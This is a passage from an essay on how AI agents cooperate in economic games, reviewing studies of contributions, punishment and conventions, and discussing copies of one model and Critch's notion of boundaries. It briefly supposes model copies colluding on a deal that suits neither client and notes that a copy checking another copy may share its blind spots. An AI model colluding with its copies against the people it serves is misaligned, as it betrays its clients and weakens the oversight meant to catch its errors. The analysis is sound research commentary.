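| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
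| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They all contributed less than the other four, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3. Reasoning may not be the cause of the models' lower contributions, because o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned harder. The two kinds of model also differ in how their developers trained them. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each.

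A better test changes only the instructions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), pairs of agents running the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, always cooperated. When it was prompted to reason step by step, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points.

His public goods game used the typical set-up of four players with 20 points each, over ten rounds. Of the 11 models with enough data, eight started close to the human average of about half their points. People's contributions usually fall to about 15%. Only one model cut its contributions, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. Final contributions ranged from nothing for Qwen3-32B to everything for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

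Sanctions didn't work on these agents as they do on people. With punishment available, final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32. Some agents punished the highest contributors from the first round, so they weren't retaliating for earlier punishment.

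The agents in the 2025 experiment cooperated more in the group with sanctions, but they mostly used rewards. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model handed out more than 0.88. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence. If the models didn't, their cooperation might not survive the arrival of an agent that stops free riding only when others force it to.

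Neither Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nor Bin Tareaf let agents refuse or expel a member, so their results are about policing rather than boundaries. Bin Tareaf came closer to testing entry in a different game, where 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on one name from a list of ten. He then introduced a minority committed to another name. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention in two of the nine models he tested. It took 30% in two others and 40% in three, and the last two kept their convention even at 40%. The figure for people is 21% to 25%. Some groups of agents can therefore keep a convention without excluding anyone, but changing a name requires no sacrifice and gives nobody a chance to free ride.

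AI could also affect whom people exclude. Many human groups rely on reputation, and they must decide how to judge somewho helps a person with a bad one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that language models agree in approving of people who help those in good standing, but disagree about people who help those with bad reputations. When the researchers put these judgements into an evolutionary model, the differences significantly affected how common cooperation became. If people ask chatbots whether to shun a neighbour, how much they cooperate may therefore depend on which chatbot they use.

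The models in these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Bin Tareaf ran all of his models on a single consumer graphics card. His results were also fragile, since listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. None of these contribution rates should be treated as a fixed trait of a model, let alone of AI in general.

### Copies of one model

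A company that deploys a thousand copies of one model has something like a clone. Under Hamilton's rule, the cells in a clone should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, because their relatedness is 1. Copies of a model don't pass on genes, but they have another reason to cooperate because they are likely to make the same choice.

In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player's partner makes the same choice with probability q.

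1. A player who cooperates can expect 3q points.
2. A player who defects can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q.
3. Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, which means that q must be more than 5/7, or about 71%.

Two copies with the same instructions could easily pass that threshold. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice doesn't cause its partner's. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, argue that AI agents are unlike the agents game theory usually studies, and that this creates opportunities as well as problems.

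Copies of the same model often cooperate, but not always. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, 10 of the 12 models cooperated with themselves in at least 73% of rounds, compared with 20% to 50% for people. The other two hardly cooperated. Two of the models stopped cooperating entirely when they were instructed to be self-interested.

The comparison between copies of a model and a clone of cells starts to fail because genes largely determine whose interests a cell serves, while for a copy of a model this depends largely on its instructions. One copy might negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller. If they cooperated as liver cells do, they could agree on a deal that suited neither client.

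Mutations also usually arise in one cell at a time, so healthy cells remain to suppress the mutant. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy, and a badly worded prompt can affect all of them at once. In the group of 1,000 agents, many agents would then fail at the same time, and so would the group's defences. A developer that uses one copy to check another's work has the same problem, because the checker may miss the mistakes it would have made itself.

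People are not part of a group of AI copies. The membrane claim suggests that copies would find it easy to keep free riders out, but cooperation within a group is little evidence of how its members treat outsiders. To find out whether copies favour each other over people, researchers would need to put both in the same game and let them choose whom to help, punish or expel. The public goods experiments with AI agents described here included no people.

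### Boundaries that protect the individual

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses "boundary" in a different sense, to mean an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space (quoted in Chipmonk 2023). His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. He hopes AI systems can learn to respect boundaries, which he wants to treat as more fundamental than preferences. An AI could then leave a person's body alone without first working out everything the person wants.

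One way to make this precise uses a *Markov blanket*. Let I be the state of everything inside, O the state of everything outside, and B the state of the boundary. B is a Markov blanket if

P(I | B, O) = P(I | B)

The equation means that once we know what is happening at the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. If everything that affects a house comes through its doors, windows and walls, someone monitoring all of them would learn nothing more about the rooms by watching the street. The equation would no longer hold if an intruder found another way in. Critch calls the separation approximate because all real boundaries leak a little.

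A boundary against free riders protects what a group produces and can shut out anyone who doesn't contribute. Critch's boundaries protect each individual, whether or not they contribute. A household that never clears the ditches might lose its place on the pasture, but its neighbours still couldn't walk into its house. His boundaries are therefore useful where organic alignment is weakest, because they would still protect people even if AI systems no longer needed them.

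Respecting people's boundaries is only a minimum, though. An AI could do that and still let them starve, or buy up the farms that feed them. Manipulation is an even harder case, because a misleading advertisement reaches people through the same eyes and ears as honest advice.

The two proposals are also in tension. Softmax describes cells whose "we" becomes an "I", and a body protects that "I" partly by killing cells that threaten it. A person who joined a group with AI systems would presumably want the group to police its members less ruthlessly, even if that let some free riders survive.
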